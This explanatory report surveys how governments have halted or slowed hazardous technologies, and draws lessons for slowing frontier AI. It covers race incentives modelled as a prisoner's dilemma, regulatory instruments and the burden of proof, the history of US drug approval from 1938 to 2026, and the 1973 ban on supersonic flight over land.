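# Historical cases of governments halting or slowing hazardous commercial technologies

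## How governments stop or slow a technology

A halt is a government act that stops firms or laboratories from making, selling, using or developing a product or technology for a time. It may last weeks or decades and cover a whole industry or a single model of aircraft. In many countries, standing agencies hold this power over medicines, aviation, nuclear plants and chemicals. They use it routinely when they refuse a licence, and in emergencies when they withdraw one.

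Artificial intelligence has made slowing a technology a political issue again. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable models so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, write that rival executives supported him. One obstacle they identify is that each firm may expect that if it slows down, a competitor will press ahead.

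### Why a firm does not hold back alone

Suppose two firms, A and B, each earn $50 million a year from an existing product, and each could launch a riskier one that customers prefer. A firm that launches alone takes $30 million of profit from its rival. Each risky product could also cause an accident that would discredit the whole industry, and this risk costs each firm an average of $10 million a year, whichever firm is to blame. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars. The figures are illustrative.

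| | B holds back | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A launches** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If B waits, A earns 70 by launching and 50 by waiting. If B launches, A earns 30 by launching and 10 by waiting. Either way, A earns 20 more by launching. B faces the same payoffs, so both launch and earn 30 each, though they would have earned 50 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

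A fine of 25 for any launch makes both firms wait, so neither pays it. Launching alone would pay 45, against 50 if both wait, and launching alongside the rival would pay 5, against 10 for waiting while the rival launches. A fine of 15 is too small. Launching still pays more, by 55 to 50 if the rival waits and by 15 to 10 if it launches, so both firms launch. Each ends up with 15 instead of the 30 it would have earned with no rule, and the public faces the same two risky products. The fine has to exceed 20 to deter launches, or 40 if the regulator catches only half of them. An enforceable ban removes the option of launching and leaves both firms at 50. If the ban covers A but not B, A gets 10 and B gets 70. This is why foreign rivalry, the fear of falling behind other states or their firms, matters so much to a government considering restraints on its own firms.

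Weak rules can also do damage by making a technology less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a generalist firm and a specialist firm that bargain over shared revenue after a regulator sets minimum safety levels. In the model, some minimums leave the technology less safe than no regulation would, while well-targeted ones improve safety and make both firms better off.

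Ice hockey is the classic example. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a 1973 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, quotes a *Newsweek* report on why professional players went without helmets even after one of them, Teddy Green, suffered a grave head injury. Their reasons were vanity, fear of opponents' ridicule and a belief that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. According to the report, helmets would spread only through fear of such injuries or through a compulsory rule. Yet the same players almost always favoured the rule in secret ballots, according to a Taipei Times article on Schelling's work (2005). They preferred a rule that made everyone wear a helmet to a game without helmets, but they preferred a game without helmets to being the only one wearing one.

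*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for early profits, the share of the danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. The payoff table includes the contest (the 30) and the shared danger (the 10 that the rival loses from each launch), but it omits time, which changes the result. In the game that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, so a government may need only to coordinate the firms. Secrecy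 makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose in each round between a safe step and a faster, better-paid unsafe one. Unsafe steps raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher ceiling would make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent ceilings. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe step if their opponent had done so in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this result was significant in only one of the two fullest statistical models.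 These findings are exploratory and come from volunteers, and companies may behave differently. They fit the idea that a common rule works partly by reassuring each side about the other's behaviour.

Firms do not always want such a rule. If accidents hurt only bystanders, the 10s drop out of the table, two firms that launch together earn 50 each, and neither gains from a ban. A safety rule also resembles a cartel, since both protect the profits of firms already in the market. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the 2026 proposals to slow AI have warned of this.

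### The instruments

Pre-market approval bars a firm from selling a product until an agency has reviewed the evidence and approved it. US drug regulation is the standard example. A stop order withdraws permission for a product already in use, as aviation authorities did with the Boeing 737 MAX. A funding pause withholds public money but does not restrict privately funded work. The US government imposed one in 2014 on gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous.

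A production cap limits how much of a product firms may make. US chemicals law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) impose one. A ban forbids a product or use altogether, as the US did with civil supersonic flight over land. An export control forbids sales abroad or requires a licence for them. The US Commerce Department has applied export controls to the hardware needed to train advanced AI models (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*).

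| Instrument | Who has to make the case | Before or after harm | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-market approval | The firm | Before | Sale; in some schemes development too |
| Stop order | The agency, to issue it; in practice the firm, to get it lifted | Usually after an accident or an alarming finding | Use and sale; design work goes on |
| Funding pause | Nobody formally; the funder decides what to pay for | Usually before | Research and development, if publicly funded |
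| Production cap | Usually the agency | Usually after evidence of harm | Manufacture, and through it sale |
| Outright ban | The agency, if it acts by regulation; a legislature needs only the votes | Either | Whatever the text names, most often sale or use |
| Export control | Usually the exporter who wants a licence | Before | Development and use abroad; work at home goes on |

These are tendencies, and the wording of a particular law can override any of them. The last column matters more for some technologies than for others. An unapproved aircraft in a hangar endangers few people, so requiring approval before sale prevents most of the harm. For AI, approval at that stage may come too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the reasons: thieves can steal a model before its release, developers use models internally and try them out on a small scale first, and some models never go on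 general sale. *Certified Safe* (2024) therefore proposes that developers obtain permission before a large training run begins, as well as before release. The US government orders that held back AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 raise the same issue, because a company may still be using a model internally that its customers cannot buy.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new hazard. In formal hearings before US agencies, the side proposing a rule or order carries the burden unless a statute provides otherwise (GovInfo). Similarly, the *Burden of proof* rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, normally places the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order". A utility must therefore justify a new reactor, but anyone seeking an order against an existing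 reactor must justify that order.

Chemical laws offer the best comparison between placing the burden of proof on regulators and placing it on companies. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) compares the US Toxic Substances Control Act with REACH, then a new European Union law. Before Congress amended the US act in 2016, the EPA could restrict a chemical already on the American market only if it produced substantial evidence of an unreasonable risk and showed that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. Under REACH, a company that wants to use a chemical of very high concern must generally show that it can control the risk.

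The American law made it easier for the EPA to act on new chemicals than on existing ones. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and by 2007 it had used its main power to limit or restrict just five chemicals or classes of chemical. It could act on a new chemical if the substance "may present" an unreasonable risk and there was too little information to judge. Reviews led to some action on more than 3,800 of 33,000 new chemicals, or about one in nine. In over 1,700 of those cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after officials had signalled that controls were coming. The burden of proof is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because no factories, workers or customers depend on a new chemical yet, so restricting it meets less opposition. The auditors could not say whether REACH worked better, since no chemical had yet been through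 its procedures.

Asbestos shows how heavy an agency's burden of proof can be. According to GAO, the EPA spent ten years preparing a rule, issued in 1989, that banned asbestos in almost all products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the agency had not presented enough evidence and had failed to show that a milder measure would not be enough, even though asbestos was one of the best-documented poisons in industrial use. The EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* list the parts of the ban that survived, which cover new uses and a handful of products such as flooring felt and rollboard.

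The EPA did not complete a ban on chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still used in American manufacturing, until 2024. A year later the Trump administration considered rewriting the ban but dropped the idea, according to PBS's *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban* (2025). In June 2026 Fifth Circuit judges heard a challenge to the ban and asked the challengers to show that they had standing to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case* (2026).

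### Halts and other slowdowns

Many technologies stall without any government deciding that they are dangerous. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that were delayed or abandoned for various reasons. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, but lost it because tastes changed. Bureaucratic infighting delayed the early Soviet missile force. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

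The working test for whether a government stopped or slowed a technology is whether firms or laboratories would have gone ahead if it had not acted. High costs, weak demand and private lawsuits can slow an industry as much as a government order can, but they don't count because they are little evidence of whether governments can restrain an industry. The test is hard to apply when several causes overlap, as in US nuclear plant licensing after the Three Mile Island accident, when new safety rules coincided with rising costs and weak demand for electricity. Maas also warns of the opposite error, in which later observers tend to assume that a technology a state gave up out of caution would never have worked.

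### Seven questions for each case

The industries differ so much that only a fixed set of questions makes them comparable.

1. Who had the power to act? Usually the answer lies in a control point, a step that every firm must pass and that the government can close, such as a licence, a certificate or a supply of chips.
2. What was the trigger, meaning the accident, finding or announcement that led the government to act?
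3. What did the halt stop, and what did it leave alone?
4. How long did it last?
5. What ended it? Some halts come with restart terms, stated requirements that must be met before work resumes. Others end with a court ruling, a deadline or a change of political mood.
6. What did it cost, and who paid?
7. Did it make things safer?

The hardest questions to settle are how much people lost because of a halt and whether it made them safer. An airline can count its losses when its planes are grounded, but nobody records the losses of patients or passengers who went without something useful. A claim that a halt saved lives depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The firm might have fixed the fault anyway, or customers might have turned to something worse.

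### Choosing the cases

Surveys of this history reach opposite conclusions, partly because they count different things. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, the writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale official prohibition of a technology over the past thousand years, and he concluded that it is very hard to refuse a technology. Maas also counts plans that governments dropped quietly, including most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have undertaken or considered, and he finds more restraint than people at the time expected. He adds that his list may be too short because there is little evidence of weapons that were never built.

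Other collections choose their cases by design. In its *Resisted technological temptations project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for technologies that people resisted despite large incentives, and records how much value they gave up and why. Its case studies, summarised in its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, cover geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. This method can explain how restraint came about, but not how likely it is, because it leaves out cases where people gave in to the incentives. Vermeer says he chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people already cite them as models for AI, and also because they differ from one another.

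In each of the following cases, a government acted against a hazard while firms or laboratories wanted to carry on. The cases span several of the instruments above, but they are not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate a success rate. People remember the halts that followed a disaster, lasted for years or later looked wise, and they forget the ones that governments lifted within months, so a list of famous halts makes restraint look more lasting than it is. For that reason, the comparison includes the brief halts to leaded petrol in 1925 and deep-water drilling in 2010, after which both industries went back to work.

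## Drug approval in the United States since 1938

New medicines in the United States need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold. Congress built this system in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time in response to a drug disaster.

### The elixir and the 1938 Act

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors already used safely as a tablet and a powder against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Before sending out 633 shipments, the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

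Selling a poisonous drug was legal, so the FDA could seize the bottles only for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the drug. They and their helpers retrieved about 234 of the 240 gallons, and patients had drunk the rest.

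A bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's own history. The deaths got the bill moving and led to stronger drug provisions, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. From then on, the maker of a new drug had to file an application with evidence that the drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the application took effect and the drug could be sold.

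### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. She thought the safety evidence was inadequate and told the company its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. She did this repeatedly while Merrell pressed her and her superiors for a decision. Early in 1961 she read a report in a British medical journal linking the drug to nerve damage, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy.

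That November, doctors in Germany connected thalidomide with severe limb defects in newborns, and the German manufacturer took it off the market. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. The drug caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey had held up the application without issuing a ban, by keeping the review period from running out. The law was weak, and a less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing.

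The 1938 Act also barely regulated the distribution of drugs for research, and Merrell had already given American doctors more than two million thalidomide tablets, supposedly for that purpose. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, credits alarm about this kind of testing for the passage of the 1962 law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on the high prices that companies charged for new drugs of doubtful value. A former medical director of a drug company told the senators that firms "market so many of their failures". Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted on that complaint alone. A scare about safety thus led to a law that was mainly about whether drugs work, even though the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. When President Kennedy signed the amendments in October 1962, he gave pens to Kelsey and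 others, according to STAT's *A 1962 law slowed drug development. Changing it could slash drug prices* (2018).

The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective for its intended use, as well as safe. They also ended approval by default, so no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it. Companies had to submit their plans for human trials, and the FDA could change or stop a trial at any point.

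### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company that wants to test a drug on people today files an investigational new drug application, which contains its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial may begin after 30 days if the FDA has not objected and an ethics board has agreed. The 1938 law also let companies sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time, but they now need the agency's approval first.

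The FDA objects to a trial by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. It can do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the danger. It can also put a later-stage trial on hold if the design is too poor to answer the question being studied. The agency gives its reasons in writing, and the company must address all of them before the trial can proceed. The FDA then has 30 days to respond, but the trial stays on hold until the agency lifts the order. In January 2000, for example, the FDA suspended the gene therapy trials at a University of Pennsylvania institute after the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer.

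This power lets the agency halt a drug's development as well as its sale. Laboratory and animal work can continue during a hold, but a company cannot get approval without human trials. The agency can therefore step in years before there is a product to sell, and proposals for drug-style approval of AI models try to copy this feature.

Human testing usually has three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to study side effects and dosage. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients for early signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. Phase 3 trials are the most expensive. The FDA's leaders estimate that one pivotal study, the kind that supports an approval, costs $30 million to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new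 clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*.

The company then files a new drug application. FDA physicians, statisticians and chemists examine the data, and inspectors may visit the factory. A standard review takes 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. The agency either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems. The company can fix them and apply again.

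The FDA can approve a drug with conditions, such as limits on who may prescribe it or a requirement for further studies once it is on sale. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, but controlled its distribution and required pregnancy tests. Since 1992 companies have also been able to seek accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that may predict a benefit to patients, and confirm the benefit in a later trial. Yet over the past two decades most approvals of adult cancer drugs were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses based on surrogate endpoints, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (2026). Regular approval does not automatically oblige the company to run a confirmatory trial.

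Withdrawing a drug's approval is harder than refusing it, because the maker can demand a hearing. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the company fought to keep the drug on sale, and the FDA did not remove it until 2023. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, but has used that power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. More often the company withdraws the drug first, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004.

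### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a drug that is ineffective or harmful, or by refusing or delaying one that would have helped. Critics have long accused the FDA of both errors, and the Cato Institute's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) found no obvious way to decide who was right. Officials have more reason to fear the first error, because patients injured by an approved drug can testify before Congress, while those who die waiting for a good one usually never learn that it existed.

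Statistics offers a way to weigh them. Because of chance, a useless drug will sometimes look good in a trial. Regulators conventionally set the bar so that this happens no more than 2.5 per cent of the time, whatever the disease. A lower bar lets through more useless drugs but rejects fewer good ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that the bar should depend on how bad the disease is. They choose the trial size and threshold that minimise the expected harm to patients. Apart from the harm done during the trial itself, the quantity to minimise is:

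*expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it anyway × harm from side effects) + (chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it × harm from the untreated disease)*

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), the working-paper version, gives the figures for a worked example. It uses American data on deaths and disability to measure severity on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05 and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. Multiplying these scores by 100 gives 71, 5 and 7 units of harm for each patient affected by a wrong decision.

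Suppose companies test 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 effective ones against each disease. The trials have the model's recommended sizes, 1,027 patients per arm for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. The table applies the model's formula at different thresholds. It counts harm as if each drug had one patient, which is enough to compare thresholds for the same disease.

| Disease | Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Total harm |
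|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 25 | 191 | 25 × 7 + 191 × 71 = 13,736 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 279 | 12 | 279 × 7 + 12 × 71 = 2,805 |
| Prostate cancer | 27.9% | 279 | 0 | 279 × 7 + 0 × 5 = 1,953 |
| Prostate cancer | 2.5% | 25 | 9 | 25 × 7 + 9 × 5 = 220 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 12 | 18 | 12 × 7 + 18 × 5 = 174 |

For pancreatic cancer, the conventional threshold does almost five times as much harm as the lenient one, because it rejects 191 effective drugs to keep out another 254 ineffective ones. For prostate cancer, the lenient threshold would be a bad mistake, and the best threshold is slightly stricter than the conventional one. The best thresholds for other diseases fall in between, such as 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The 2019 version puts the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 per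 cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If only one in ten did, the best threshold for the same pancreatic cancer trial would fall to between 8 and 9 per cent, which is much closer to the current 2.5 per cent but still well above it. The model also assigns the same side effects to every useless drug and leaves out any loss of trust among doctors who see one approved drug after another fail.

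### The price of the 1962 law

Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the cost of the second kind of error. In his raw figures, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not previously marketed) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To separate the amendments' effect from other possible causes of the decline, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without them. He fitted a statistical model to the years 1948 to 1962 that explained the number of new drugs by the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It accounted for 80 per cent of the variation, including a steep drop from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Using figures for later years, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25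 a year to the amendments.

Having fewer new drugs might still have been a net benefit if the missing ones were worthless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, demand for their new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience, and fallen more than demand for drugs introduced after the law. He used such differences to estimate the money saved on useless drugs and compared it with the benefits that patients lost. He found that the losses were much larger, and estimated the net cost as equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. His calculation excluded the law's effects on safety.

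FDA officials replied that the missing drugs were mostly minor and that important advances had continued. Peltzman's data provide some evidence against this. If the law had screened out only weak products, the remaining drugs should have sold better on average, but each important new drug captured about 0.1 per cent of prescriptions both before and after 1962. However, that comparison excludes diuretics and oral contraceptives. Without them, the share of prescriptions going to important new drugs fell by almost two-thirds, but with them it fell by a third, from 1.77 to 1.18 per cent.

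Other critics argued that chemists had already made the easy discoveries, so the flow of new drugs would have slowed anyway. A model fitted to 15 years of data from a boom cannot rule this out. Britain provides a better test because it did not adopt an equivalent efficacy rule in 1962. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The American flow therefore fell by a little over half relative to the British one, whereas Peltzman's model implies a fall of two-thirds for the same years. He thought the comparison understated the damage, since British firms also wanted to sell in America and might drop a drug whose sales would not cover the cost of American trials. The law probably cut the flow of new drugs substantially, but his claim that it caused the entire decline is too strong.

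The delay in American drug approvals relative to Europe became known as the drug lag. The FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979). The agency approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975, both after long delays. The lag also had benefits. Practolol, a heart drug that Britain allowed in 1970, never reached the American market, and British doctors later found that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings.

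Delay became harder to defend in the 1980s, when people with AIDS protested that they would die before the FDA finished its reviews. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the FDA promised to meet deadlines. Within a decade, typical approval times fell from more than two years to just over a year. The standard of proof stayed the same, so a shortage of staff had caused much of the earlier delay. However, the deadlines may have made some approvals less safe. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times.

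Later work has extended the argument to vaccines and generic drugs. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that faster vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. It also finds that easier entry for generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines, discouraged some innovation, but that consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost from reduced innovation.

### Clearing out the old drugs

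The 1962 law also applied to drugs that companies had started selling since 1938 with proof only of safety. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to organise panels of experts, who began in 1966 to judge whether these products worked. By 1984 the agency had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective, or about three in ten, and it ordered such products off the market. Some companies resisted. Upjohn went to court to keep selling Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics that the experts had condemned, and lost in 1970.

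These results are the best evidence that the efficacy rule did some good, since doctors had gone on prescribing ineffective products for years. They do not directly refute Peltzman, because he counted new compounds, whereas the panels judged every product, including the many mixtures and copies of older drugs. Introductions of these mixtures and copies also fell after the law, from about 298 a year to 94, but patients probably lost less from this than from the fall in new compounds. The review lasted almost two decades, during which patients went on paying for drugs that did not work. Officials took far longer to remove an existing product than to block a new one, as they did with chemicals already in commerce when American regulation began.

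### Why companies obeyed

Drug companies obey the FDA partly because shipping an unapproved drug across state lines is a federal offence. But they also often go along with requests that they could fight, or withdraw a drug before the FDA orders them to. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) attributes this to the agency's reputation. Kelsey's stand made the FDA famous as a protector of patients, and doctors, scientists and members of Congress came to trust its judgement. A company that attacked the agency risked looking careless with people's lives, and would have to bring its next drug to the same reviewers.

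Reputation also helps explain the FDA's caution. An approval is hard to reverse, and a drug that proves harmful damages confidence in the other drugs the agency has approved, so the FDA benefits from waiting for more evidence even when patients do not. Carpenter also found that officials had begun to consider effectiveness during the 1950s, before Congress required it in 1962. If so, the change in 1962 was less abrupt than Peltzman assumed in his before-and-after comparison.

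The system also benefited drug companies. Doctors cannot test a new drug themselves and have good reason to discount its seller's claims, so the FDA's independent judgement makes a good drug easier to sell. Peltzman recognised this possibility in a footnote. He noted that a private certifier would struggle because people who had not paid would use its findings, and doctors would distrust it if drug companies paid. A government certificate could therefore increase demand by more than the cost of obtaining it. He tested whether this had increased the number of new drugs and found that the number had fallen, but approval could still be valuable to the companies that win it. Their support for renewing the user fees that finance the FDA suggests that they value a competent regulator.

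Not everyone in the industry came to support the FDA's requirements. In a STAT article, a research scientist who spent 19 years at Upjohn recalled colleagues joking that the agency's demands left them little time to discover drugs. Large companies can also afford trials more easily than small ones, so some of the industry's support may come from the protection the requirements give against competitors.

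### Faster reviews and thinner evidence in 2025 and 2026

For decades the FDA read the 1962 law as requiring at least two convincing trials, the second to guard against a fluke. Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* (2026) explains that if a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one trial, it will pass 250 times in 10,000, but it will pass two independent trials only about six times. The two-trial standard is far stricter than the best threshold for any of the 25 diseases in the Bayesian model, but the model assumes a well-run trial, and a second study can also expose flaws in the first.

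In February 2026 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that the agency would by default require one trial with supporting evidence. It can still ask for two, for instance when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measured only a surrogate. The announcement changed less than it seemed to, because Congress had allowed approval on a single trial since 1997. About 60 per cent of first-of-a-kind drugs approved over the previous five years had relied on one study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Kaplan (2026) reviewed approvals from 2016 to 2024 in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* and found that the most common number of supporting studies had been one since 2017.

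Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, expected the one-trial policy to matter mainly for common diseases, since cancer and rare-disease drugs were already being approved on one trial. In the Bayesian model, the case for leniency is weakest for common, milder conditions. The policy also shifts part of the burden of persuasion from companies to the FDA. The agency must now explain why it wants a second study, when companies previously had to explain why one was enough, as the consultant Steven Grossman observed in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* (2026). Another industry adviser, Deva Puranam, warned in European Pharmaceutical Review that chance results would pass for breakthroughs under the new standard.

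The FDA also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the agency's decision to treat this evidence as information from outside the study rather than as personal belief. These methods may allow smaller trials, but using earlier evidence is different from adjusting the threshold to the severity of the disease.

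Makary also tried to speed up reviews. In June 2025 he launched a voucher programme that promised decisions in one to two months for drugs that served national priorities, and a council of political appointees oversaw the reviews. Of the 22 drugs given vouchers, 12 had won approval by November 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* (2026). By then the FDA had awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May, and Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, though an FDA spokesperson said that work on it was continuing. Liu reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) that the agency also appeared to have stopped publishing its rejection letters.

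In September 2026, the FDA launched a separate pilot focused on the start of human testing, as Wu reported in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026). Under the plan, outside research institutions help companies write and review the protocols for first trials in people before the application reaches the FDA, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* (2026).

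The government promised faster decisions while cutting the staff needed to make them. The FDA lost about 3,500 employees in early 2025, and at least ten people led its two main review centres between then and May 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* (2026). Several biotechnology companies said officials had gone back on earlier guidance. In February 2026 the agency refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine because of the comparison vaccine used in its trial. Moderna said officials had agreed to the trial design beforehand. A week later the FDA agreed to review the application, on condition that the company run a further study in older adults.

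These complaints fit Carpenter's account, because companies that plan trials years ahead need a regulator whose requirements they can predict. New directors had restored some of the industry's confidence by November 2026, but the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026). The agency also had no permanent commissioner. The White House had withdrawn its nominee, Heidi Overton, on the eve of a Senate committee vote, and in December it again chose Sara Brenner as acting FDA commissioner, as Gardner reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026).

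## The ban on civil supersonic flight over land

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned airliners from flying at supersonic speed over American land in 1973, almost three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. The ban did not follow an accident, unlike the drug laws that Congress tightened after two disasters. Airlines could still fly supersonic aircraft across the Atlantic to New York, but the aircraft had to stay below the speed of sound over land.

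### A race between governments

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union soon started work on its own supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* American officials feared losing a market that US manufacturers dominated. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the FAA, warned President Kennedy that staying out would eliminate 50,000 jobs and leave American airlines buying foreign aircraft. In June 1963, a day after Pan Am took options on Concorde, Kennedy committed the United States to building a bigger and faster supersonic transport (SST). Boeing won the contract in 1966, and the government paid most of the development costs.

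The programme's supporters argued that America had to continue because others would build supersonic airliners anyway, so withdrawing would lose the sales without sparing anyone the noise. This assumed that airlines would buy the aircraft in large numbers. It also wrongly assumed that Americans would hear the booms whoever built the aircraft. A government controls its own airspace and can ban supersonic flights by foreign aircraft, whether or not it has an aircraft industry to protect.

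A new British government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but it stayed in the project because Britain's treaty with France had no exit clause and government lawyers warned that France could claim heavy damages.

### Eight booms a day

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a cone of compressed air behind it. People hear a bang where the cone meets the ground, all along the route and not only where the aircraft first passes the speed of sound. The physicist William Shurcliff, who led the campaign against the supersonic transport (SST), said the bang from the aircraft of his day could be heard across a strip 40 to 60 miles wide. If the strip is 50 miles wide, the bang from a single 2,500-mile flight across the country would be heard over 125,000 square miles, roughly the area of New Mexico.

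Nobody knew how people would react to sonic booms day after day, so in 1964 the FAA ran a test over Oklahoma City. Air Force jets flew over the area, home to about 750,000 people, from 3 February to 30 July, according to *Sonic-Boom Exposures During FAA Community-Response Studies* (Hilton, Huckel and colleagues, 1964). They made eight supersonic passes a day and produced 1,253 booms in all. The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed a representative sample of almost 3,000 adults three times. Interviewers presented the survey as a general one about life in the area, so that its purpose would not bias the answers. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reported the results. Boom strength is the sudden extra pressure on the ground, measured in pounds per square foot (psf).

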